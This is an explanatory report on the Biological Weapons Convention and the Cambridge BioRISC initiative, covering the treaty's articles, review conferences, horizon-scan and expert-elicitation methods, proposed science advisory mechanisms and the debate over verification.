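# BioRISC and the Biological Weapons Convention

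## What is the Biological Weapons Convention, and what is BioRISC?

The Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention) is the treaty by which nearly every country has renounced biological weapons, which are disease-causing organisms or toxins spread to harm people, animals or plants. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. A country that joins becomes a state party and promises to follow the rules. The Convention has no inspectorate to carry out verification, which is the use of declarations, inspections and similar procedures to judge whether a state party is keeping that promise.

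BioRISC, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, is a small academic group that began work in 2019. Its members collect and sort evidence about biological risks for policymakers. Many of those risks have little to do with weapons. They have written most of their work on the Convention with researchers from other institutions, especially the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that works on global catastrophic threats.

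### What the Convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which left states free to make and store them. Article I of the Convention, reprinted in full in the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), commits states parties never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The same commitment covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article I does not list use among the banned acts, but a state that complies has no biological weapons to use, which is presumably why UNODA writes that the Convention "effectively" prohibits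 their use.

The treaty bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose rather than by listing forbidden organisms, a rule diplomats call the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state holding more than any vaccine programme could explain would be in breach. The criterion also means that a toxin nobody could synthesise in 1972 is banned as soon as someone makes it for a hostile purpose, without an amendment to the treaty.

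Defining the ban by purpose makes violations harder to identify. An inspector who finds a fermenter and a freezer full of pathogens has found nothing illegal, since vaccine makers own the same things, and must then ask what the owners want them for. States parties also need to know what new techniques make possible before they can say which activities still have a peaceful justification. Much of the argument over verification and over scientific advice to the Convention comes from this choice in Article I.

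The whole treaty runs to fifteen articles. Under Articles II and III, states parties must destroy any biological weapons they hold, or divert them to peaceful purposes, and must not help anyone else to acquire them. Five other articles come up constantly in debates about reform, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview of the treaty, summarises them along these lines:

| Article | Subject | What it provides |
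|---|---|---|
| IV | National implementation | Each state party takes whatever national measures it needs to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory or under its control. |
| V | Consultation | States parties consult one another and cooperate to solve problems in applying the Convention. |
| VI | Complaints | A state party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and all must cooperate if the Council does so. |
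| VII | Assistance | States parties help any state party that a violation has put in danger. |
| X | Peaceful cooperation | States parties share equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology as fully as possible. |

The Convention does not apply automatically in domestic law, so Article IV requires each state party to pass its own measures, in whatever form suits its legal system. Complaints under Article VI go to the Security Council, where five countries hold a veto, so a complaint against one of them or a close ally is unlikely to succeed. Article X is part of the bargain that persuaded poorer countries to join. It also requires states parties not to hamper one another's economic or technological development, which can conflict with tighter controls on biological materials.

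### How states parties run it

Article XII provides for a review conference in Geneva about every five years, where states parties assess the Convention and take decisions. They have held nine since 1980, according to the United Nations brochure *Biological Weapons Convention*, and the tenth is due in 2027. States parties have used these conferences to agree how to interpret and carry out the articles, adding to the working rules without changing the Convention's text.

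Between review conferences, states parties meet every year and have at times held separate meetings of experts. Each review conference sets the programme for the years that follow. The ninth review conference, held in November and December 2022, adopted a programme for 2023 to 2026 and created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention. A background document from the United Nations (2025) outlines the programme.

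In practice, states parties take decisions by consensus, so one state can block a measure that all the others want. The rule protects small states from large majorities and gives every state a say in the decisions that bind it. It also rewards obstruction, and disputes over procedure can hold up a meeting before it reaches matters of substance. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey of 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a yearly meeting that was deadlocked on procedure and unable to agree on anything substantive. Amending the treaty formally requires less agreement. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of states parties have done so.

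States parties work in regional groups to prepare for meetings. For decades the three groups were the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and a large group of non-aligned and other states. Russia left the Eastern European Group at the 2022 review conference and announced that it would form a "Group of One".

The Implementation Support Unit, a small office within UNODA in Geneva, supports all of this work. States parties fund the unit and the meetings according to the UN's scale of assessments. UNODA estimates that Israel would owe $11,922 if it joined and Djibouti $21. Djibouti pays the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, which implies a total budget of about $2 million. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention does not require each country to have a national authority. Review conferences have only encouraged governments to name a contact point. Negotiations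 on a protocol that would have added verification failed in 2001. The closest thing to routine disclosure is the yearly confidence-building measures, in which states parties report on their own laboratories, programmes and outbreaks.

Published membership figures differ by one. SIPRI counts 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, and NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington) also gives 190. UNODA gives 189, which is the safer figure because the office counted 187 in *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, before the two accessions, and lists every state still outside. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, still used 189 on 1 November 2026, which suggests that no state has joined since.

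### Where BioRISC came from

Des Browne, a Labour peer, described the new BioRISC initiative to the House of Lords on 15 May 2019, in a debate on biosecurity. Lord Gardiner, the minister who answered for the environment department, called it "fully engaged" in the project, according to St Catharine's College. BioRISC formally launched at the Houses of Parliament on 16 July. St Catharine's College's *Biosecurity* lists five panellists at the launch: an evolutionary geneticist, an expert on invasive species, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, the government's chief plant health officer and an MP who had been shadow environment secretary. None of them held a post in arms control, and the group's later work also focused mostly on other areas.

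The David and Claudia Harding Foundation funded BioRISC. Its director was William Sutherland, who then held the Miriam Rothschild chair of conservation biology at Cambridge and whose career has centred on getting scientific evidence into policy. The University of Cambridge described the initiative as "largely led by" Sutherland and David Aldridge, a zoologist who works on freshwater invaders such as the quagga mussel. Browne brought political experience, having been Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008. CSER's page for Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues' *80 Questions for UK Biological Security* also lists him as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

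Among the leading members, Catherine Rhodes had the closest ties to the Convention. According to a University of Cambridge profile, she led CSER while holding a research post at BioRISC, and her interests included work to strengthen the treaty.

### One word for mussels, pandemics and weapons

Many diplomats use "biosecurity" to mean keeping dangerous pathogens away from people who would misuse them. BioRISC's members use the term far more broadly. In August 2024, the St Catharine's College page about the initiative used it to cover environmental protection, natural diseases of people, animals and plants, accidental releases, and the deliberate use of biology to do harm.

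The college gave two reasons for treating these together. The first is that failures in different fields may follow similar paths, so a good point of intervention in one suggests where to look in another. The second is that action in one field affects the others. In a 2021 article, BioRISC members and others argued that epidemiologists and invasion ecologists would do better to work together, because invasive species and infectious diseases both follow from environmental damage and global change, and both do most harm in communities that have never encountered them.

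The comparison only partly fits the Convention. Biological weapons can target crops and livestock as well as people, so someone who knows how plant diseases cross borders can usefully advise a treaty body. But the hardest disputes under the Convention depend on whether one government believes another about its intentions, which is not an issue in managing an invasive species such as the quagga mussel. A method for finding the weak point in a shipping route is little help in those disputes.

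The programme's breadth also explains why so little of it concerns the treaty. The projects on the college's 2024 page included a database on managing invasive plants, options for slowing the spread of COVID-19 and talks about insurance against bioterrorism. The page mentioned the Convention by name once, because a United States working paper for the treaty's 2020 expert meetings had mentioned an article on biosecurity governance that came out of a workshop BioRISC helped to run and fund.

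### The methods

BioRISC's projects share a set of techniques for getting usable answers from scattered evidence and experts who disagree. In a solution scan, researchers list every option they can find for a problem before choosing among them. The Irish government used their list of COVID-19 options in planning the end of lockdown, according to St Catharine's College's *BioRISC policy* (2021). A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. BioRISC's early results on water-borne invasive species suggested that the most effective step was to keep them out of Britain, followed by acting quickly once they arrive.

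Expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine the judgements of many experts, is the technique that matters most for the Convention. BioRISC and CSER researchers have favoured the IDEA version (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts look into a question and answer it privately, compare their reasoning with the others', and answer again in private. The organisers then combine the results. Answering privately keeps the most senior person from deciding the group's answer, and the discussion helps experts correct misreadings and find missing facts.

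A horizon scan applies the same idea to developments that are still emerging. Sutherland has run one on conservation every year since 2009. In the most recent, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 participants submitted 96 issues. Each participant scored the eligible ones from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact, without seeing the others' scores, and the organisers turned the scores into ranks. Thirty-five issues went on to a workshop, where people who had not proposed an issue examined it critically. Everyone then scored again, and the 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list. Such a list is one informed group's judgement of what is worth watching, not a forecast, and a different panel might well have chosen differently.

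### Is BioRISC still active?

By July 2021, BioRISC had produced more than 30 peer-reviewed publications, according to the college. The University of Cambridge's *Predicting and responding to future biosecurity threats to the UK* (2022) suggests that the group was still active in November 2022. There is less evidence of its activity after that. The college's page about the group was still online in August 2024, but the latest dated activities on it were from 2021.

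Sutherland gave up the Rothschild chair in autumn 2023. The latest clear statement of who was in charge of BioRISC comes from CIEEM, the British professional body for ecologists, which wrote when it gave him its 2024 medal that he was running it. By November 2025, his St Catharine's College profile, *Professor William Sutherland*, listed him as an Honorary Fellow and did not mention BioRISC. He is still active in research, and the University of Cambridge's *Prof William Sutherland CBE FRS* lists him as a Research Professor with papers from as late as July 2026. His 2026 conservation scan carries no BioRISC affiliation and had other funders, though a conservation exercise is weak evidence either way.

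BioRISC has probably become inactive without formally closing. Its last known head is Sutherland, and it is unclear whether anyone runs it as of December 2026.

### Who wrote what

Work in this field is easy to credit to the wrong institution, because the same few people hold several posts and their institutions list the same papers. Some work is clearly BioRISC's own, such as the evidence on invasive species that its team gave to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, described in St Catharine's College's *BioRISC government report published*. Very little of the work relevant to the Convention is so clearly BioRISC's.

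Most of this work is joint between CSER and BioRISC. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) lists CSER first among its affiliations and BioRISC second, while the 80 questions paper, which Kemp and colleagues published a year later, reverses the order. Both papers also have authors from well outside Cambridge. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) was a joint CSER and BioRISC contribution to the UK government's review of its biological security strategy, with collaborators from Bath, Bradford and London Metropolitan universities. It shows one way the two bodies could divide the work. Tom Hobson of CSER led the drafting, and the eleven authors included four BioRISC members and one BioRISC associate.

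People connected with BioRISC also did work elsewhere, or before the initiative existed, that should not be credited to it. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), which Rhodes and Sutherland co-wrote, used methods that BioRISC later adopted, but it came out two years before the launch and the credit belongs to CSER and its partners. Rhodes's contributions to studies by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the US National Academies are not BioRISC's work either, nor is her earlier work on ethics teaching with the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre. These projects help explain what BioRISC's people knew about the Convention when they started.

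## How could the Convention keep up with science, and what has BioRISC contributed?

Article I defines what it bans by purpose, so it already covers new science, but the Convention has no standing scientific body to tell states parties what that science makes possible. BioRISC's main contribution here is the horizon scan, a method it shares with CSER. Neither group designed the method with the Convention in mind.

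### Two days a year

States parties planned a two-day Meeting of Experts on science for each year from 2018 to 2020, which also had to cover risk management and a code of conduct for scientists. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the last meeting until 2021. Ninety-six delegations attended the 2019 meeting. The chair wrote up the conclusions, but according to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), delegations had not agreed on the paper and it "had no status". Governments with few biologists of their own therefore had other countries' presentations but no shared assessment of them.

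The meetings also depended on what governments chose to bring. Only twelve states parties, plus the non-aligned group, submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the eighth and ninth review conferences, according to *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), written on behalf of the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific organisations. *A key role for scientists in strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Shang, Sheff and Dando, 2023) points out that many of the diplomats who read such papers change posts regularly and never build up the expertise to judge them.

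At the ninth review conference, in 2022, states parties decided to develop a science and technology review mechanism, a standing arrangement for telling them what scientific advances mean for the Convention. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), they agreed to develop the mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, which did not commit them to establishing it.

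### How a horizon scan works

The bioengineering scan that Kemp and colleagues published in 2020 is the best documented example of the Cambridge method. A panel of six researchers recruited the participants, aiming to balance plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and to have about half the group be new since an earlier scan in 2017. The group had 38 people from six continents, 23 of them natural scientists and 15 from the social sciences and humanities. Recruitment probably matters more than the later calculations, since an issue nobody in the group knows about cannot reach the list.

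Each participant then submitted two to five issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. The right scale is hard to judge, because an issue can be too broad to guide decisions, such as "dual-use research" (research that could serve both good and harmful ends), or too narrow, such as a single conference about it. For the 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues had shown participants one topic framed at five levels of detail and asked them to aim for the middle. Kemp and colleagues added a step, secretly asking two participants to propose more speculative ideas, because forecasting exercises tend to miss unlikely events with large consequences. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 issues remained.

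Private scoring came next. Participants had about three weeks to give every issue a score from 0 to 1,000, never using the same score twice, and to mark whether they had heard of it before. People use such scales differently, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − that participant's average score) ÷ (standard deviation of that participant's scores)

Suppose one participant's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 50. An 800 from the first and a 350 from the second both become a z-score of 1, because each person has placed the issue one standard deviation above their own average. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

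At least two participants then researched each surviving issue as "cynics". Twenty-five of the 38 participants met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed the issue kept quiet until three others had spoken, and two participants had secret instructions to argue against the prevailing view. Nobody pressed the group to agree. After each discussion the participants scored the issue again in private, and the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores made the final list.

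The second round produced a very different ranking. Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 before the workshop, as had four of the final top five. Deliberation probably changed people's minds, as Kemp and colleagues infer, but 13 people had also dropped out between the rounds, including the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, so the different panel may explain part of the change. A large change also does not show that the second list was better.

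There is little evidence that such lists prove accurate. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which the IDEA procedure did well against prediction markets, and a review of a long-running health forecast that was right on 14 of 18 issues. These results are more encouraging for forecasts of published science than for forecasts of weapons work, which states hide. Forman and colleagues suggest reviewing past scans relevant to the Convention to see how useful they were, a test that is overdue and would take little effort.

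### What the scans said about the Convention

Kemp and colleagues left their 20 issues unranked and grouped them by when they would matter: five within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six later. Most concern farming, medicine or the environment. A few have a clear bearing on weapons:

- "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers and may never ask what an experiment is for
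- better methods of designing proteins, which could make toxins easier to produce
- advances in neuroscience that someone could turn into chemicals for incapacitating or controlling people

The Biological Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, which is hard to apply to cloud laboratories because the people carrying out an experiment may not know its purpose. Kemp and colleagues note this gap between research and intent but never mention the Convention. They name only one arms treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and warn that police use of new neurochemicals could erode it, although the same entry also raises the prospect of undeclared biological warfare.

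The 2017 scan, in which 27 participants from Britain and the United States cut 70 issues to 20, came a little closer. In an entry on military funding for biological engineering, Wintle and colleagues listed the Convention among the treaties that governments should check such programmes against, and added that the treaties might need renegotiating to take in new technology. The Convention's central ban probably does not need this, because it already covers new technology. Wintle and colleagues also warned, more usefully, that a state that studies possible attacks to defend against them may create the capabilities it fears, and that rivals may respond in kind.

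### Governance as a set of experiments

BioRISC also contributed to an argument about how governments and institutions oversee biology. Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020), in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, observed that people keep making rules to prevent misuse but seldom find out whether they work. Most rules assume that officials already know which organisms to worry about and that restricting access is the answer. Evans and colleagues wanted policymakers to treat each rule as a hypothesis by writing down its assumptions, deciding in advance how to measure success, collecting evidence (including near misses) and comparing results with others.

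Their best example is iGEM, a yearly genetic engineering competition for about 6,000 students and community-laboratory members. Its organisers used to check teams' genetic sequences against those of known pathogens. When they reviewed these checks, they found that the checks raised false alarms and missed other work with security implications, so they began screening sequences by what they do. The FBI, another of their examples, built links with amateur biologists and gathered data on how scientists saw law enforcement, but it did not set measures of success at the start, which made it harder to tell what the outreach had achieved.

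iGEM's organisers can learn quickly because they see thousands of participants every year. States parties get much less feedback. Biological attacks are so rare that a country with poor controls may go decades without one, so they would have to compare something more frequent, such as near misses in laboratories. Still, the idea suits Article IV, under which each state party chooses its own national measures. Nearly 190 countries are already running different arrangements, and what they lack is a systematic way to learn from one another.

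The article came out of a July 2019 workshop in Cambridge, which Sam Weiss Evans organised through BioRISC and CSER. CSER calls it "a workshop we ran", although BioRISC shared the work. Two of the article's authors listed CSER as an affiliation, and none listed BioRISC.

St Catharine's College says that paragraph 16 of the United States working paper for the 2020 Meeting of Experts mentions the experimental approach, and cites this as evidence that the article reached the Convention. Lohman (2020), in *Governance for Advances in the Life Sciences*, presented that working paper for the State Department at an October 2020 webinar and did not mention the article in her slides. Some of her points are similar to the article's, such as the need for flexible rules that governments revise as they go. But she also invited states parties to discuss harmonising their measures, which would leave them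 with fewer differences to compare.

The citation shows that American officials knew of the article and thought it worth mentioning, but not that they changed a policy, let alone that other states parties did. The officials may not have learned of it through BioRISC, since three of the article's authors worked at US government institutions: the National Defense University, an Army research centre and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute.

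### Designs for a review mechanism

The main designs for a review mechanism came from outside BioRISC. Before the initiative existed, Catherine Rhodes and Malcolm Dando, a Bradford biologist and arms control scholar, set out options for a scientific advisory panel in a chapter of *A Web of Prevention*. Russia formally proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee in July 2016. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed an advisory forum of experts in 2019, according to a report at the time by BWPP, a network of non-governmental groups that follows the treaty.

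Governments were fairly open to an advisory board. Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* names China, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States among the states willing to consider one. Britain and India preferred to talk about a review mechanism, and Cuba doubted that a board was feasible.

Participants in these debates often look to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a model. The draft that states parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating is more complicated. It would combine a Review Group, open to an expert from every state party, with a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people from that group. The Review Group would gather information, the Reporting Committee would turn it into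 advice, and temporary working groups would bring in outside specialists. The International Science Council's 2025 paper suggests improvements to this draft.

| Design | Members | Independence | Who sets the questions | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW board | 25 experts with rotating terms | Members serve in a personal capacity | The OPCW's Director-General; members also propose topics for the main review | The Director-General publishes a formal response |
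| Trieste trial, 2024 | 38 invited experts from 32 countries | Science academies ran the meeting | The organisers, with help from an earlier online meeting | Participants informally endorsed a report without recommendations |
| Draft mechanism for the Convention | One expert per state party, and a committee of up to 25 | Governments nominate; the chair and vice-chairs help select the committee | States parties; experts can also pick topics for a study before each review conference | Experts adopt reports by consensus and include minority views |
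| Changes suggested by Forman and colleagues | Governments find nominees through open calls; scientists chair | Reports do not give the nationality of dissenters | Experts can raise topics as they arise, and chairs can query requests | A respected UN disarmament official might respond formally |

The hardest choice is what to do when the experts disagree. Forman and colleagues fear that delegations would judge a dissenting view by the dissenter's nationality. They want the experts to make recommendations only where they agree, and otherwise to set out the competing views without saying who holds them. Speakers at an August 2026 event held by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), and the Implementation Support Unit thought that recording dissent openly could be more useful than hiding it. The two positions are compatible if a report explains the disagreement in full without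 naming who holds each view.

The speakers also agreed that the mechanism should only advise, which would make it easier for governments to accept but also to ignore. At the OPCW, the Director-General formally responds to the board's findings and explains to governments why they matter. The Convention has no such official, so its scientists would need to write short briefs and talk to diplomats directly to get anyone to act on their work.

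### AI as a trial subject

The InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies, tested the two-body design using artificial intelligence as the topic. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the large group. The smaller committee met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024, and its conclusions appear in the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

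The participants thought that two kinds of AI, large language models and biological design tools, were especially relevant. Biological design tools help researchers design proteins and other molecules. They could speed up the discovery of medicines, but could also help someone design toxins. The participants pointed out that software produces only information, and that making a weapon from it still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI. They also worried that attention to AI could distract governments from older and more probable threats.

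Parts of this assessment were soon out of date. The participants said that AI models could not reason their way to research questions and hypotheses, though they expected such limits to ease. By late 2026, models could do this. A committee that took its questions only from a review conference every five years would have little chance of keeping up, which supports Forman and colleagues' case for letting experts raise topics themselves. The Trieste participants wanted AI to be a standing item on any future body's agenda. Others have already begun to monitor it. Speakers at a second UNIDIR event in August 2026 described a RAND project that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk.

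The meeting was an encouraging but easy test of the design. Scientists from many countries, with an Iranian and an American among those supporting the chair, produced a joint text in two days. They worked under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, and they did not try to write recommendations. Experts nominated by governments would find it harder to agree on advice, such as which research should be more tightly controlled.

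### What a horizon scan could add

A horizon scan would be most useful at the start of the draft mechanism's work, when a group with an expert from every state party would suggest far more topics than a committee of 25 could study. Forman and colleagues propose that the large group score topics from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, relevance to the Convention and potential for weaponisation, which is close to what the Cambridge scans do. If the scoring were also private, as it is in those scans, experts could give high scores to topics their governments disliked without anyone finding out.

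The Cambridge procedure would need some changes before the Convention could use it. Its organisers tell participants to avoid issues that are already well known, so a familiar danger scores badly however serious it is. That rule suits a scan of emerging issues but not the Convention, since a weapon need not depend on recent science. Scoring novelty and danger separately would fix the problem. Kemp and colleagues considered splitting their scores and decided that the extra work for participants would bring little benefit, but a treaty body has more reason to do it. It would also have to be open about its devil's advocates, because delegations that already distrust one another would probably see a secret role as manipulation.

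Even a well-adapted scan only selects topics. Ten minutes of discussion is enough to decide that a topic deserves study, but someone must then study it and explain the findings to diplomats. Scientists can say whether a technique would work and what other uses it has. Governments will insist on judging for themselves whether a particular state party intends to use it for peaceful purposes.

A scan also cannot supply political legitimacy. Six researchers chose the 2020 panel, which listed no participants from Russia, China, India or Iran. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that most participants came from developed economies and that policymakers were under-represented. The panel's makeup matters little in a scientific journal, but in Geneva, where one state can block a decision, a delegation could dismiss the same list as the opinion of Western academics, however careful the scoring. The draft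 mechanism addresses this by letting every government nominate an expert, though some may nominate people who repeat the official position. Private scoring would make it easier for those experts to disagree with their governments, but it could not make them independent.

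## What does this work say about verification and confidence-building?

BioRISC does not appear to have published a detailed position on verification or confidence-building measures. Its main text on the subject is *80 questions for UK biological security*, a research agenda that Kemp and colleagues published in January 2021 to guide research under the British government's 2018 biological security strategy. Only one of the 80 questions names the Convention.

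### How the group chose its questions

A panel of six, including Rhodes, Sutherland and Browne, invited 59 experts in April 2019, and 41 joined. Most came from universities and government agencies. Some knew the Convention well, including John Walker of the Foreign Office's arms control research unit and Malcolm Dando.

The panel asked each participant to talk to colleagues and then propose 5 to 25 questions. Participants consulted 168 other people, 60 of whom supplied questions directly, and the organisers merged overlapping proposals into a list of 450. In June, 32 participants voted for the best tenth of the questions in each field they knew. At a one-day workshop in Cambridge on 17 July, the day after BioRISC's launch in Parliament, 35 participants used the votes to help sort the questions into gold, silver and bronze. In the final session, they demoted 11 of the 80 gold questions and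 promoted 11 others.

Every question had to be answerable by a realistic study, and the answer had to be factual and free of value judgements. Participants also had to name a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the list depends on who took part. For instance, nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. People in such exercises tend to prefer general questions to specific ones, and the process had no step for finding neglected questions about unlikely but severe events. Kemp and colleagues suggest using devil's advocates as a remedy, which the Cambridge horizon scan tried three months later. Kemp and colleagues also did not tie the questions to any theory of risk. They were still confident that a similarly diverse group would produce similar results, but did not test this.

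### What the questions ask about the Convention

In their introduction to the questions on misuse, Kemp and colleagues write that the Convention has "no meaningful verification measures such as declarations or on-site inspections" and that many states parties lack effective national measures. They do not say what a verification system should look like, and none of the 80 questions mentions confidence-building measures.

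Question 69 is about how new technologies could help monitor and verify the development, production and use of biological weapons. Question 74 concerns what new means might make the Convention work better, and how to assess the effect of the changes. These are topics for research, and choosing them did not commit anyone to supporting inspections. Kemp and colleagues warn that some participants may not endorse every question on the list.

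Question 69 meets the rule about factual answers fairly well. Researchers could hide traces of a dangerous organism in a mock laboratory and measure how often inspectors with portable DNA sequencers find it. But the result would not settle whether the method is good enough to use. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, one of which is making weapons. Their methods catch a guilty laboratory nine times in ten and wrongly flag one innocent laboratory in twenty. They would flag about 50 innocent laboratories, so the chance that any flagged laboratory is the guilty one would be:

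0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) ≈ 0.018, or less than 2 per cent

The numbers are invented, but the problem arises wherever violations are rare. Governments would disagree about whether probably catching one violator is worth 50 false accusations, which is a value judgement.

Question 74 doesn't fit the rule well, because states parties disagree about what the Convention should do better. Iran's delegation, for example, wants more technology transfer and fewer sanctions, while Britain's puts more weight on national laws and controls. A study could show that a reform produced more reports or uncovered more errors in them, but not that either result matters more than access to vaccine technology. The second half of the question is still useful, because a government that says in advance what it expects from a reform can later find out whether it was wrong.

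Rhodes was no more definite in a talk she gave in 2020 to the British branch of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Her slides, British Pugwash's *Avoiding Catastrophe from Misuse of Biology*, list four areas for strengthening the Convention: the Implementation Support Unit, the review of science and technology, "Verification?" and Article X. She may have added the question mark because she doubted that verification could work or that states parties would agree to it, or simply to start a discussion. The international movement was less hesitant in 2026, when Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* listed a verification regime as one of three pillars of a stronger treaty.

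### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and ask what happened to any that is missing. This method, material accountancy, works poorly in biology because a few cells can grow into a large culture within days. Russia has nonetheless revived proposals for lists of pathogens and equipment and for judging compliance by quantities. Littlewood and Lentzos argue in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) that this approach cannot work for a treaty that bans things according to their purpose.

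The type of laboratory is not a reliable guide either. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) point out that a weapon could come from a network of small laboratories with DNA synthesisers and AI design tools, not just from a laboratory with the highest level of containment. They also think lists of dangerous organisms can create false confidence, since a skilled team could turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one.

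Biological defence is probably the hardest case, because scientists who prepare for an attack may need to study how one would work. King's College London (2022) describes research by Filippa Lentzos's team, which identified biodefence programmes as the area where someone could most easily turn research to harmful ends. The team considered Cold War methods of assessing compliance increasingly outdated and wanted more qualitative evidence about how laboratories work.

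Verification can be worthwhile even if inspectors cannot prove a country innocent. According to UNIDIR (2023), a verification regime aims to increase assurance that states parties are complying and to investigate suspected breaches promptly and impartially. If inspectors find an undeclared production line, other governments have good reason to ask questions, even though the discovery does not prove that anyone is making weapons. A state that expects inspections must also spend more on hiding what it does. But a clean inspection may reassure people who should still be worried, and inspectors may learn commercial or defence secrets from laboratories that have done nothing wrong.

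### The protocol that failed in 2001

States parties came closest to a verification system in the 1990s. In 1991 they set up an expert group called VEREX, which identified 21 possible measures. The Ad Hoc Group then tried to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its draft would have required states parties to declare relevant activities and accept on-site inspections. It also provided for investigations of suspected breaches and an international organisation to run the system.

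The details were difficult to agree on from the start. An earlier draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have required each state party to declare its biological defence facilities every year, along with its past offensive and defensive programmes. Negotiators had put square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, around "all" before "facilities" and around "military" in the heading. They had therefore not settled whether a government could leave some sites out.

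The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Several delegations wanted to carry on. According to CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's reports from the Convention's meetings, they could have done so if the group had not needed consensus.

Who is to blame for the Convention's weakness is still in dispute. China, Iran and Russia have tended to trace it to the American decision to end the talks. UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022) instead says that the negotiations failed to produce a regime robust enough to ensure confidence in compliance. Both accounts can be true, since the draft may also have been too weak to do what its supporters wanted.

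### Binding rules or an opt-in system

Littlewood and Lentzos describe a choice between two models. In the first, a treaty binds every member to the same declarations and inspections, and its organisation works by consensus. In the second, each state party joins only the arrangements it supports.

BioRISC researchers sorted the 2024 positions on verification into three camps. China, Iran and Russia favoured a single binding agreement, though for different reasons. The United States, Britain and the European Union preferred to improve existing arrangements step by step. A varied third group, including Denmark, Malawi, Panama and Singapore, was willing to consider either model and wanted to work out first what verification would involve.

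The camps were closer than they sound. The European Union could accept national declarations based on the existing confidence-building measures, and the United States suggested making some of those measures legally binding. In November 2024 the United States and six other states parties also proposed visits to maximum-containment facilities to familiarise outsiders with the laboratories' work. The American position has since become less clear. By August 2026 the US delegation was questioning references to legally binding measures in the Working Group's draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

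The argument for binding rules is that the governments others most want to inspect are the least likely to volunteer. The objections are mostly practical, since states parties have failed to agree on such rules for decades, and a state that dislikes inspections can prolong negotiations indefinitely while appearing to support their aim. Voluntary laboratory visits could start sooner and would show which inspection methods work. However, they seem a poor way to catch a government with something to hide, and some governments see voluntary measures as a distraction from a binding agreement.

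### Grading compliance

Zakaria and Naik offer a way around the demand for a simple yes or no. States parties would first agree what a responsible country should have in place, such as screening of DNA orders, safe laboratory procedures and protection for databases of pathogens. A designated body would then compare each country's reports with information from other sources, including its reports to the World Health Organization and under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Each country would receive one of five grades:

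| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | The state party meets every agreed requirement. |
| Substantial compliance | It reports, but some of its measures are inadequate. |
| Satisfactory compliance | Its measures are inadequate in every category, but they improve each year. |
| Unsatisfactory compliance | Its measures are inadequate in every category and do not improve. |
| Incomplete compliance | It does not report. |

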